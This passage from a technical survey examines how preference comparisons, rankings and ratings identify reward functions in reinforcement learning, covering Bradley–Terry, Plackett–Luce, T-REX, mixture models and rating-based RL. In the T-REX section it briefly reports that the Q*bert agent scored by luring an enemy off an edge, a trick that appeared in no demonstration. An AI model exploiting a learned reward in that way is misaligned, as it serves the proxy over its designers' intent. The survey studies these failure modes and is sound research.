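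Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but some condition is. In an example with one state, three actions with rewards 0, x and 1, and γ = 0.2, later rewards can outweigh a difference of at most 0.25 at a given step. If x is between 0.25 and 0.75, the first action on which two sequences differ therefore always decides which is better. So x = 0.3 and x = 0.7 produce the same order of all sequences, although no scaling and shifting turns one reward function into the other. This hardly matters in practice, where γ is typically 0.9 or more.

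Including impossible sequences matters a great deal. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where every path ends in a leaf and earns nothing afterwards, the returns of possible trajectories need not be related by scaling and shifting. The small decision problem is such a tree. A rater could separate r₁ from r₂ by comparing two imaginary trajectories, one that visits B twice in a row and one that visits A and then C. With γ = 0.9, these are worth 1.9 and 3.6 under r₁, and 5.7 and 3.6 under r₂. But the environment never produces either trajectory, and Theorem 3.11 remains a bound for the trajectories it does produce.

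### Wrong policies from perfect answers

Knox and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at behaviour. They state in Theorem 3.2 that partial return fails their test of identifiability when people always choose the segment with the higher sum of rewards and split evenly on ties.

One of their two counterexamples closely resembles the small decision problem. A safe action earns 0. A risky action either wins an amount r_win or loses 10, with equal probability, so it is the better action when r_win is above 10. But for every positive r_win, people prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. If the true value of r_win is 11, a reward function with r_win = 9 fits every answer but leads to the wrong action. The value of m is 10/21 for the true function and 10/19 for the other, just below and just above one half.

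Error-free preferences based on regret still distinguish the two, but Knox and colleagues note that a simpler form of regret does not. This form takes the value of a segment's first state and subtracts the segment's rewards and the value of its last state, so when transitions are random, a lucky outcome still lowers the segment's regret.

Their other counterexample involves no chance. From the starting state, the agent can end the episode at once with a bad step, or take a detour of two steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the bad step has a reward of −3 and every other step has a reward of −1. The detour then totals −2 and is the better route. People who compare single steps report that the bad step is worse than the others and that the others are equally good. They would report the same if every other step had a reward of −2, but the detour would then total −4 and ending the episode at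 once would be best. The data can't distinguish these two cases because they don't include a comparison between one step and two. Knox and colleagues lengthen the detour to give a counterexample for any fixed segment length.

### Comparing lotteries

Comparisons can reveal cardinal information if people can compare lotteries, meaning probability distributions over trajectories. A careful rater choosing between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability q and A otherwise prefers the lottery exactly when q is greater than m. A single question at q = 1/2 separates r₁ from r₂. Each further question can halve the interval in which m must lie, so ten answers can locate m to within about a thousandth. Each answer is still only "better" or "worse", and the cardinal information comes from the probabilities in the questions.

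With more outcomes, the same procedure places each of them between the best and the worst, leaving only the scale and a common shift undetermined. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, which Skalse and colleagues translate into rewards in their Theorem 3.12. Error-free preferences over all lotteries determine the reward function exactly up to positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps. None of these changes affects the optimal policies in the environment. Noisy comparisons with a known β would also determine the scale, but an agent doesn't need it.

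Marklund and Van Roy (2024) observe in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people can't practically compare distributions over infinite trajectories, because even one such trajectory contains too much for a person to process. They propose that people who compare short segments also consider what is likely to happen next, so each segment stands for a lottery over its continuations. The segment's score is the sum of its rewards plus V(s), the person's estimate of future reward from the segment's last state, s.

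Marklund and Van Roy assume that some reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries, with γ approaching 1. They also assume that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when the person prefers the lottery of its continuations, under some policy and some rules of the environment that the person has in mind. Under that policy and those rules, long-run state frequencies must not depend on the starting state. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a pair of functions r and V reproduces the person's error-free order of all segments, then r represents the person's preferences over lotteries. Order is enough because segments can have any length and contain any sequence of steps, so repetitions of one step can measure the reward of another.

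The person's beliefs about the environment may even be wrong. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot on a grid must reach a treasure quickly, and the person wrongly thinks that a robot that moves off the left edge reappears on the right. This person therefore likes segments that end at the left edge. A learner that fits both functions attributes this preference to a high V at that edge, whereas one that assumes that the person judges by regret and has correct beliefs infers a large reward for moving left, and the robot pushes against the edge.

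### When order is enough

In a deterministic environment, choosing a policy from a given starting state amounts to choosing a single trajectory. The trajectory with the highest return still ranks highest after any increasing transformation of the returns, so a complete, error-free ranking of whole trajectories determines the optimal policies. The detour example does not contradict this, because nobody in it compared the two complete routes.

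Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make this argument for language models. A common way to use a reward model is to generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. For this purpose a learned score r̂ only needs to agree with the true reward r about order:

(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) > 0

for every two responses y₁ and y₂ with different rewards. Then r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r, and the same response wins. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency, and conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is one way to obtain it but not a necessary one.

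Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that predicts from a response alone whether it will win a comparison. If the answers contain no errors and every response meets the same mix of opponents, a response's win rate is the share of opponents that rank below it. For the outcomes A, B and C, these rates are 0, one half and 1, whether the true reward is r₁ or r₂. The classifier therefore keeps the order but replaces the gaps in reward with gaps in rank. This does no harm if the only task is to pick the best response.

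Noise only makes that task harder. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) considers using M comparisons to compare every pair once in a set of about √(2M) responses. A thousand comparisons are enough for 44 responses. The paper shows that error-free answers reveal the order of the whole set and therefore its best member. With Bradley–Terry noise, one can choose the response with the largest share of wins, and its expected shortfall from the best in the set tends to zero as the set grows.

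Language-model training often depends on the gaps between scores as well as on which response scores highest, even though every response is a sure outcome. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected score minus a penalty, of strength λ, for departing from the original model. Under the best policy, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If A, B and C are equally likely at first and λ is 1, the trained model produces C 94% of the time under r₁ and 72% under r₂.

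### Preference losses on error-free answers

A training objective has to turn a finite set of answers into a reward function. For each answer, let Δ be the return of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other, under a candidate reward function. The candidate is consistent with the answers if every Δ is positive. Assume that the hypothesis class contains at least one consistent function and is closed under positive scaling, meaning that if it contains R, it also contains cR for every positive c. The class of linear reward functions with unrestricted weights is closed in this way.

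The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss of the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, is the sum of log(1 + exp(−Δ)) over the answers. Multiplying a consistent function by ever larger numbers brings every term closer to zero without reaching it, as with the three careful answers in the previous section. No function therefore minimises the loss, and the solution set is empty, so it is trivially minimal and as incomplete as possible. Sun and colleagues cite a related warning by Azar and colleagues that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, can overfit badly when the preferences are deterministic.

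A common remedy is to add a penalty of λ times the sum of squared parameters. In the small decision problem, let the parameters be the three returns. The penalised loss is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimiser. Suppose the data contain each of the three comparisons once. Replacing the returns (a, b, c) of A, B and C by (−c, −b, −a) then leaves both the loss and the penalty unchanged. Because the minimiser is unique, the replacement must leave it unchanged too, so B is at zero and A and C are equally far on either side. Therefore m is 1/2 for every λ, and the objective excludes both r₁ and r₂.

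With other sets of questions, similar symmetries put B elsewhere.

| Error-free answers in the data | m in the penalised fit | Better action at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| C over A, C over B | 0 | risky |
| B over A, C over A | 1 | safe |
| All three | 1/2 | neither |

The answers in every row are correct under both r₁ and r₂. The recommended action depends on which questions someone happened to ask.

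A strong penalty can make the fitted returns contradict the answers. As λ grows, the fitted returns become proportional to each outcome's wins minus its losses. Suppose B beats ten worse outcomes and loses once to C, which appears in no other comparison. The difference is 9 for B and 1 for C, so the fit puts B above C. The solution set is then neither complete nor minimal.

The loss can instead require a margin, for example by summing max(0, 1 − Δ). This sum is zero exactly when every Δ is at least 1. All its minimisers are consistent, and every consistent function has a multiple among them, because its gaps are positive and finite in number, so a large enough factor raises them all to at least 1. The solution set is therefore minimal, and complete except for scale. It includes r₁ but not r₁/2, and this omission is harmless.

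For linear reward functions, each requirement of this kind is a linear inequality in the weights, so standard linear programming software can search for a solution. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a linear program in place of the logistic loss when preferences contain no noise. The solver returns one reward function even when several satisfy the inequalities, and the answers alone do not determine which one it returns.

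The pair-counting loss avoids even the restriction on scale. It counts the answers for which Δ is zero or negative, so it is zero exactly for the consistent functions. Its solution set is therefore complete and minimal. But a small change in the parameters usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the loss is useless for gradient descent.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) smooths the count with tanh(αΔ), which rises gradually from −1 to 1 as the gap Δ goes from very negative to very positive. As α tends to infinity, the curve becomes a step, and the paper proves that a reward function is then a global minimiser of the loss if and only if it matches every human preference. At any finite α, no reward function in a class closed under scaling attains the minimum, as with the logistic loss, because multiplying a consistent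 function by a larger c moves every tanh(αcΔ) closer to 1 without reaching it.

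## Rankings of several trajectories with random errors

People who rank several trajectories can make mistakes, just as people who compare two do. The standard model of such mistakes, Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best trajectory, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, compare this to drawing balls from a bag, where each ball's chance is its own quality value divided by the total value of the balls still in the bag. In reward learning, the quality value of a trajectory τ is exp(βG(τ)). The probability of the ranking τ₁ ≻ τ₂ ≻ … ≻ τ_K is then the product, over all positions j, of

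exp(βG(τⱼ)) / [exp(βG(τⱼ)) + exp(βG(τⱼ₊₁)) + … + exp(βG(τ_K))].

For two trajectories this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For the small decision problem with β = 1, it gives these frequencies:

| Ranking, best first | Frequency, r₁ | Frequency, r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| C, A, B | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| B, C, A | 4.6% | 26.1% |
| A, C, B | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| B, A, C | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| A, B, C | 0.1% | 0.4% |

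The share of correct rankings is almost the same under both reward functions, so it barely helps to tell them apart. The mistakes differ a lot, because raters tend to swap A and B under r₁, where those two are close together, but B and C under r₂. In twenty rankings, the order C, A, B has a 91% chance of appearing at least three times under r₁ and a 3% chance under r₂.

### What the frequencies determine

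The probability of picking B first and the probability of picking A first have the same denominator, so their ratio is

P(B first) / P(A first) = exp(β[G(B) − G(A)]).

This ratio is about 2.7 under r₁ and 20 under r₂. If β is known, the logarithm of the ratio gives the difference in return, and the same works for every other pair. Adding a constant to all returns multiplies every quality value by the same factor, which cancels in the ratios, so the constant can't be recovered. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) fixes the constant by requiring the utilities to sum to zero. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) makes a similar choice and sets the noise scale to 1. If β is unknown, m can still be recovered but the scale can't, as with pairs.

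Unlimited rankings of whole trajectories contain the same information as unlimited noisy comparisons of them, so they leave the same ambiguity in the reward function. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that B ranks above A, regardless of where C ranks, equals the Bradley–Terry probability. (In the table, the three rankings with B above A add up to 73% under r₁.) Ranking frequencies therefore determine comparison frequencies. Conversely, comparison frequencies determine the differences in return, which determine every ranking frequency.

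All this requires that the rankings connect the trajectories. A single ranking connects all the trajectories in it, but two separately ranked groups must share at least one trajectory. Zhu and colleagues also treat rewards that are weighted sums of known features, where the condition concerns how the trajectories' features differ. If all the trajectories within each ranking have the same speed, the data do not determine the weight on speed.

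Weak connections can also lead to poor choices. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones, but their measure of error gives little importance to differences that seldom occur in the data. In a four-action problem they construct, choosing the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best by a fixed amount on average, however many comparisons there are. They propose choosing by a pessimistic estimate instead, which lowers the estimated reward of actions that the data cover poorly.

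The model also relies on Luce's choice axiom, which requires the odds between two items to stay the same regardless of which other items are available. Raters can violate it when some items are nearly identical. Suppose B and C have equal returns and a rater puts each first half of the time. If a copy of C is added, the axiom requires each of the three to come first a third of the time. A rater who treats the copies as one option may still put B first half of the time, and a learner that fits the model to first choices will then estimate a higher return for B than for C.

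### Fitting whole rankings or splitting them into pairs

A learner can maximise the probability of the full rankings, or it can split each ranking of K trajectories into its K(K − 1)/2 implied comparisons and fit Bradley–Terry to those as if they were independent. OpenAI used the second method to train the reward model for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The comparisons within a ranking are not independent, but each one on its own occurs with the frequency that Bradley–Terry predicts, which is enough for the second method to approach the true differences in return. Han and Xu prove that both methods converge as the number of items grows, if the rankings connect the items well enough.

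When people rank the same outcomes repeatedly, the split fit produces returns for which each outcome's expected position equals its average position in the data. B's average position is 2.22 under r₁ and 1.78 under r₂. At even odds and for any β, the risky action is better exactly when B's average position is worse than second. Raters who made no errors would always rank B second, wherever it lay between A and C.

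A ranking that may contain errors has to be split into all its pairs. Comparisons between neighbours are enough only when the ranking is error-free, because they then imply the rest. Under r₁, for example, the true odds of C over A are about 55 to 1, but they are only 17 to 1 among rankings in which C and A are neighbours. The two are neighbours only when B is ranked first or last, which happens mostly by mistake.

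Zhu and colleagues show that the full fit is more efficient in the limit, meaning that its estimates vary less when the number of rankings is large. For a finite number of rankings, they prove a worse error bound for the full fit, which grows with K², but they think this is because their analysis is loose. They also consider only short rankings, since people find it hard to compare more than about seven options.

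The split fit has its own advantage if raters don't work from the top down. Suppose a rater using r₁ repeatedly removes the worst remaining outcome, with the same kind of noise. The order C, A, B then appears 26.1% of the time instead of 25.2%, and B, C, A appears 3.4% of the time instead of 4.6%. Each pair comes out in the right order exactly as often as before, so the split fit still recovers m = 1/4. The full fit wrongly assumes top-down ranking and gives about 0.245. That error is harmless here, but it shows that the full fit's efficiency depends on a more detailed assumption about how people rank.

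Experiments haven't clearly shown whether fitting full rankings or splitting them works better. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a model that processes images and text rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They fitted the rankings both ways, and one or the other had the highest success rate among the preference-based methods in two of three tasks. Katkuri and colleagues also cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting was faster and did better in experiments, although their theory predicts that the full fit gains from longer rankings.

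Computation can also be a reason to split rankings into pairs. If people give only part of the order, computing the full likelihood may require adding up the probabilities of every complete ranking that fits, and ten trajectories have about 3.6 million possible orders. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) calculates how much accuracy splitting loses in such cases and how to weight the pairs to limit the loss.

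### T-REX and ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which made ranked trajectories a practical source of rewards for deep reinforcement learning. Earlier methods usually fitted a reward function that made the demonstrations nearly optimal, which kept the agent close to the demonstrator's level. T-REX fits one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, so the agent can outperform the best of them. It splits the ranking into pairs and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss.

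In the main experiments, trajectories were ranked by their true returns, without errors. Training on whole trajectories would then have provided only ordinal information, and the loss would have had no minimiser if the hypothesis class was closed under scaling and contained a function that reproduces the ranking. But T-REX mostly trains on short segments, 50 steps long in the robot tasks, and labels each pair according to the ranks of the trajectories they come from. A segment from a higher-ranked trajectory is therefore labelled as better even when its own return is lower.

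These wrong labels can give the loss a finite minimum, but they differ from the errors a rater makes when two returns are close, because they depend on how quality varies within each demonstration. If similar segments occur in several demonstrations, their learned score reflects how highly those demonstrations rank. The gaps between learned returns need not match the gaps between true returns.

The designer must also set some quantities that the loss does not determine. In the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues divided the output of each of five networks by its standard deviation, averaged the results and subtracted a fixed penalty for the effort in the joints. The normalisation, not the ranking, therefore set the balance between reward and penalty. In Atari games, they passed each step's reward through a function with values between 0 and 1, so every extra step adds to the total reward. Comparing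 segments of equal length cannot show whether extra steps should do so.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221 to the best demonstration's 32, but in Hero it scored zero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q\*bert the agent scored 32,346 to the best demonstration's 800, although the learned reward tracked the true one poorly. The agent had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the reward.

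Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on rankings that contained errors. In Hopper, performance dropped little until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. For the Atari demonstrations, online workers compared pairs, and 63% to 88% of their labels were correct, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

### When rankers want different things

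So far, all the rankings have come from one true reward. Suppose instead that half the raters rank by r₁ and half by r₂. B then ranks above A 84% of the time, and C ranks above B equally often. A split fit of a single reward function puts B exactly halfway between A and C and makes the two actions tie, although each half of the raters clearly prefers one of them.

A mixture model assumes g groups, each with its own returns and its own share of the raters. The probability of a ranking is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by their shares. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the groups' rankings cannot be recovered. Half of the raters rank four responses A, B, C, D, and the other half B, A, D, C. If each rater sees only three of the responses, the data look the same as if the halves had ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The halves disagree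 about the order of A and B and about the order of C and D, but no set of three responses contains both pairs, so the data cannot show which order of A and B goes with which order of C and D.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a mixture of g Plackett–Luce models over K items is not identifiable if K ≤ 2g − 1, and Li and colleagues restate this result for language models. Rankings of two or three items therefore cannot, in general, identify even two groups.

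The proof uses 2g different groups, each of which rates all items but one as equally good. The probability of a ranking in such a group depends only on the position of the odd item, so K numbers describe the group. Since 2g is greater than K, the groups' lists of numbers are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero for every ranking. The probabilities in each group add up to 1, so the weights add up to zero, and some are positive and others negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side and rescaling gives two mixtures with no group in common but identical ranking frequencies.

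Li and colleagues end their proof there, but one of the two mixtures could have more than g groups, which the model doesn't allow. Zhao and colleagues supply the missing step by constructing weights of which exactly g are positive and exactly g are negative.

This is a worst case that relies on ties. Zhao and colleagues also prove that with at least six items, a much larger number of groups is generically identifiable, meaning that the exceptions are a negligible part of all possible parameter values. The limit for K items is ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! groups. For rankings of ten items, identification can fail with six or more groups, but it almost never does with 24 or fewer. The result does not cover rankings of fewer than six items. Zhao and colleagues mention a study that fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election, and warn that quite different blocs might fit equally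 well.

Two groups can be identified from four items, even if people don't always rank all four. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), it is enough to know which item people pick from every set of two, three or four. Recording who gave each ranking can help even more, because if one person ranks the same trajectories often enough, that person's returns can be estimated from their rankings alone.

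Li and colleagues try to avoid the limit by lengthening the rankings. Their method, MoPLEx, generates extra responses with a language model and places them, unordered, below the responses that people ranked. They state that the mixture is identifiable with at least g extra responses, provided no group gives two of them the same score. The proof also requires different groups to score the same response differently, which doesn't follow from that assumption.

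More importantly, the theorem assumes that people could have ranked any response first, including the new ones. In MoPLEx, nobody judges the new responses, so the lengthened rankings contain no new opinions that could distinguish the groups. The new responses' low position is a guess, though a plausible one, since more than 81% of them scored below the existing responses in a check with trained ranking models.

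MoPLEx nevertheless worked well in tests. On a dataset in which four criteria each rank four answers, it assigned 71% of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27% for mixtures of Bradley–Terry models. It predicted 75% of pairs correctly. Accuracy was 71% without the extra responses and 66% with a single group, so most of the gain over a single group did not require longer rankings. The limit applies to a fixed list of items with unrelated scores. A language model, however, scores related texts in related ways across thousands of prompts, which may supply some of the missing information.

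### Ranking comparisons by their strength

ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method for using signs of preference strength, applies Plackett–Luce to comparisons instead of trajectories. The score of a comparison is the winner's return minus the loser's. The method ranks comparisons by a signal such as response time, with the fastest answer first, but only within groups where the signal means the same thing, such as one person's answers. It adds an artificial item, the anchor, with a score of zero at the bottom of each ranking. The loss then favours reward functions under which every winner has a higher return than its loser and stronger preferences have larger differences in return.

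The probability of a ranking of two trajectories is exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1), where s is the return of the higher-ranked trajectory minus the return of the other. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the same dataset can contain both pairwise comparisons and longer rankings.

In the small decision problem, three correct answers are equally likely under r₁ and r₂. Suppose the signal also shows that the preference for C over A was the strongest and the preference for B over A the weakest. The formula gives this ranking a value of 0.43 under r₁ and 0.076 under r₂, so the order of strengths favours r₁ by a factor of almost six.

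Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the method identifies returns to the same extent as Bradley–Terry does. Ordinary Plackett–Luce determines scores only up to a common additive constant. In this method, the scores are differences in return, so reversing a comparison must reverse the sign of its score. Adding a nonzero constant to every score would violate this, so the differences are uniquely determined. The returns themselves can still all shift by the same constant, as they can under Bradley–Terry.

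That argument concerns which returns produce the same scores, and does not establish that minimising the loss leads to the true returns. Two comparisons between items of equal return have eight possible results, since each comparison can go either way and either can be the stronger. The formula gives each result a value of 1/6, so the values sum to 4/3 instead of 1. The loss is therefore not a true likelihood once a ranking contains more than one comparison, and the usual reason for expecting unlimited data to reproduce the true frequencies no longer applies.

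The benefit of longer rankings depends on the quality of the signal. When Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among four annotators as the signal, accuracy rose with the number of comparisons per ranking. When they shuffled the strengths of half the comparisons, the longest rankings did worse than plain Bradley–Terry. Rankings of two comparisons were much less sensitive to the noise.

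## Ratings fitted to intervals of return

One way to learn a reward function from ratings is to give each rating class its own interval of returns and search for a function that puts every trajectory's return in the interval for its class. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RbRL, a method based on this idea.

### From predicted returns to class probabilities

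RbRL first puts the predicted returns on a common scale. If Ĝ(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under a candidate reward function, its normalised return is

x(τ) = (Ĝ(τ) − Ĝ_min) / (Ĝ_max − Ĝ_min),

where Ĝ_min and Ĝ_max are the lowest and highest predicted returns among the rated trajectories. The worst trajectory gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the small decision problem, the normalised return of B is just m, so it is 0.25 under r₁ and 0.75 under r₂.

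The method then divides the range from 0 to 1 into n intervals with boundaries 0 = b₀ ≤ b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ = 1, and class i occupies the interval from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁. The number of trajectories the rater put in each class determines the inner boundaries. If the rater called 30 trajectories bad, b₁ lies halfway between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted returns. Each interval therefore contains as many trajectories as its class, though not necessarily the same ones. White and colleagues chose this rule because some people give high ratings more freely than others. The boundaries move as training changes the predicted returns.

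The probability that the rater puts a trajectory with normalised return x in class i is

Qᵢ(x) = exp(−k(x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(x − bⱼ)(x − bⱼ₊₁)).

The product (x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁) is negative if x lies inside the interval and positive if outside, so the most probable class is the one whose interval contains x. The designer sets the positive number k, and a larger k represents a more reliable rater. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log Q_c(x) over all rated trajectories, where c is the class the rater chose.

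With ratings, unlike comparisons, a rater can report that two trajectories are both bad, but the normalisation removes this advantage. Adding a constant to all the predicted returns, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves every x unchanged, so the loss cannot tie "bad" to any particular level of return. If all segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step also leaves every x unchanged. That constant can determine whether an agent tries to end an episode or prolong it, as Knox and colleagues showed for comparisons.

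### The squared return cancels

The formula looks as if it depends on the square of the return. Multiplying out the exponent gives

−k(x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁) = −kx² + k(bᵢ + bᵢ₊₁)x − k bᵢbᵢ₊₁.

The term −kx² is the same for every class, so it cancels between numerator and denominator. What remains is linear in x, and the log-odds of two neighbouring classes are

log[Qᵢ(x) / Qᵢ₋₁(x)] = k(bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ₋₁)(x − bᵢ).

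At the boundary bᵢ, the two classes are equally likely. Above it, the higher class is more likely, and its odds grow faster with return when the two intervals are wider.

This also shows that adding classes makes the modelled rater much less reliable unless the designer raises k. With n equal intervals, the log-odds of a class over its neighbour are k/n² at the middle of the class's interval. For k = 30, the value White and colleagues use to illustrate the formula, a trajectory whose return is in the middle of a central interval gets its own class with probability 93% if there are three classes, 62% if there are five and 52% if there are six.

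### Where the loss puts each class

Hold the boundaries fixed for now and take one trajectory that the rater put in class c. The derivative of its loss with respect to x is

k[Σⱼ Qⱼ(x)(bⱼ + bⱼ₊₁) − (b_c + b_{c+1})].

Each sum bⱼ + bⱼ₊₁ is twice the midpoint of interval j. The derivative therefore compares the average midpoint, weighted by the predicted probabilities, with the midpoint of the class the rater chose. The average rises with x, so the loss is convex and has a single lowest point.

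For the lowest class, the average midpoint is always above the class's own, so the derivative is positive everywhere and the loss pulls the returns of these trajectories down to 0. By the same argument, it pulls returns in the highest class up to 1. Each middle class has one return at which the average midpoint equals its own. The loss pulls all the class's trajectories to that return, or to the nearer end of the range from 0 to 1 if it falls outside.

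White and colleagues acknowledge that RbRL may learn a less refined reward function than one learned from comparisons, because it isn't designed to distinguish trajectories in the same class. With fixed boundaries the effect is stronger, because the loss pushes the returns of trajectories in the same class together.

They also state that the probability of a class peaks at the middle of its interval, but this is true only of the numerator, and the denominator also changes with x. In their illustration, with five equal intervals and k = 30, the probability of the lowest class is 76% at its midpoint of 0.1 and 92% at 0. The second class peaks at about 0.298 instead of 0.3, and only the central class peaks exactly at its midpoint. Uneven intervals move the peak further from the midpoint. With three classes and boundaries at 0.2 and 0.4, the middle class peaks at about 0.314 instead of 0.3.

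### Can the true reward fail to minimise the loss?

Kharyal and colleagues state in the second half of their Proposition 1 that the true reward function need not be in RbRL's solution set. They start from the derivative, which they give correctly apart from some muddled indices, and then state that the loss is lowest when every return in a class equals the lower boundary, upper boundary or midpoint of the interval. The counterexample is a true reward function that places every trajectory's return slightly above the midpoint of its interval.

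The statement about the minima is wrong in general. At an inner boundary, two classes are equally likely, so the rater's class has a probability of at most one half, and the derivative isn't zero there. The loss for a trajectory must have its minimum at a boundary only for the lowest class, at 0, and the highest class, at 1. For a middle class, the minimum is exactly at the midpoint only in special cases, such as when the intervals are arranged symmetrically.

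The counterexample also conflicts with the normalisation. Some trajectory must have a normalised return of exactly 0, so the lowest class cannot lie entirely above its midpoint. Moving only the trajectories in a middle class fixes this, and the conclusion still holds.

Suppose the rater in the small decision problem calls A bad, B neutral and C good, and the boundaries are fixed at one third and two thirds. By symmetry, the loss for B is lowest when its return is 0.5, for any k. The only returns for A, B and C in the solution set are then 0, 0.5 and 1, up to shifts and positive scaling. These returns make the safe and risky actions equal at even odds, although r₁ favours the risky action, r₂ favours the safe one, and both fit the ratings.

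The solution set is incomplete even when the true reward function has every outcome in its proper interval. A reward function with B at 0.4 meets this condition, and the loss still excludes it. The loss also excludes r₁, but r₁ has B at 0.25, inside the interval for bad outcomes, so the boundaries could explain its exclusion.

The cause is a mismatch between the noise model and the ratings. If the rater made mistakes at the rates the formula predicts and rated the same trajectory many times, the loss would be lowest at the true value of x, because the average midpoint in the data would match the model's average there. A single error-free rating affects the loss in the same way as a trajectory that always lands in one class, so minimizing the loss moves x to wherever that class is most likely.

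### What changes when the boundaries move

The boundaries move in RbRL, and the proof in Kharyal and colleagues' paper doesn't cover this. In the small decision problem, b₁ lies halfway between A and B, at m/2, and b₂ lies halfway between B and C, at (1 + m)/2. Any reward function that ranks the outcomes correctly therefore puts each one in the right interval, so the objection about unsuitable boundaries no longer applies. The table gives the total loss for k = 30.

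| Reward function | Normalised return of B | Loss, boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3 | Recomputed boundaries | Loss, recomputed boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.125 and 0.625 | 0.18 |
| B halfway | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.014 |
| r₂ | 0.75 | 1.84 | 0.375 and 0.875 | 0.18 |

Recomputing the boundaries makes the loss much lower for r₁ and r₂, but the loss is still lowest when B is halfway between A and C. Proposition 1 therefore holds for the method as White and colleagues describe it.

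Training reaches the same point if each update treats the current boundaries as constants. Starting from r₁, the boundaries are 0.125 and 0.625, and the updates move B towards 0.41. As the boundaries change, B rises further and settles at 0.5.

The result changes slightly if the optimiser also accounts for how the boundaries respond to the returns. With k = 30, two neutral trajectories then settle at about 0.48 and 0.52, whatever their true returns are. Class sizes also affect where B is placed, even though more examples of A give no information about where B lies between A and C. If ten trajectories end in A and only one each in B and C, the lowest loss puts B at about 0.56, which makes the safe action better than the gamble.

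A small k causes a worse failure. With k = 1, the total loss is lowest when B ties with A or with C, which contradicts the ratings, so the solution set is neither complete nor minimal. If each update treats the boundaries as constants, a learner that starts from r₁ moves B down to A, and one that starts from r₂ moves it up to C. The minimum switches from the ties to the halfway point somewhere between k = 2 and k = 3.

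With two classes, there is no middle interval. If the rater calls A and B bad and C good, the loss gives B the same value as A, so m is 0 and the risky action looks better. If the rater calls B good, m is 1 and the safe action looks better. A rater who has r₁ in mind but sets a low bar for "good" would therefore get the wrong action. These ties are consistent with the ratings, which don't order trajectories within a class, but the loss still excludes r₁ and r₂.

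### Experiments with simulated and human raters

White and colleagues first tested RbRL with simulated raters on Walker and Quadruped, simulated robots with two and four legs. The raters gave 1,000 ratings for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped, each of a 50-step segment. They rated each segment without error by its return under the environment's own reward, using thresholds that divided the range of possible returns into equal parts. A preference-based learner received error-free comparisons instead of ratings.

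Over ten runs, more classes helped in Walker, where RbRL with five or six classes outperformed the preference-based learner. In Quadruped, RbRL outperformed the preference-based learner when it used two or three classes, and adding more made it worse. White and colleagues suggest that their choice of thresholds may be the cause.

A later paper gives returns for plain RbRL that follow much the same pattern. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, ran it ten times for each number of classes, with these average returns and standard errors:

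| Rating classes | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 633 ± 49 | 454 ± 89 |
| 4 | 606 ± 44 | 308 ± 62 |
| 5 | 723 ± 41 | 228 ± 40 |
| 6 | 798 ± 29 | 200 ± 46 |

If ratings contain no errors, splitting the existing classes into smaller ones adds information. Going from three equal classes to six splits each class in two, yet the return in Quadruped fell by more than half. The loss or the training procedure must therefore be using the information poorly. A fixed k could contribute, since it makes the model treat fine-grained ratings as less reliable, but neither paper tests this.

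The number of classes also affects how consistently a human rater can use them. One of the paper's authors rated the running robot Cheetah on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each scale. Scales of three to seven classes worked better than scales of two or eight. White and colleagues think a person can attach a clear meaning to each class only if there are few of them.

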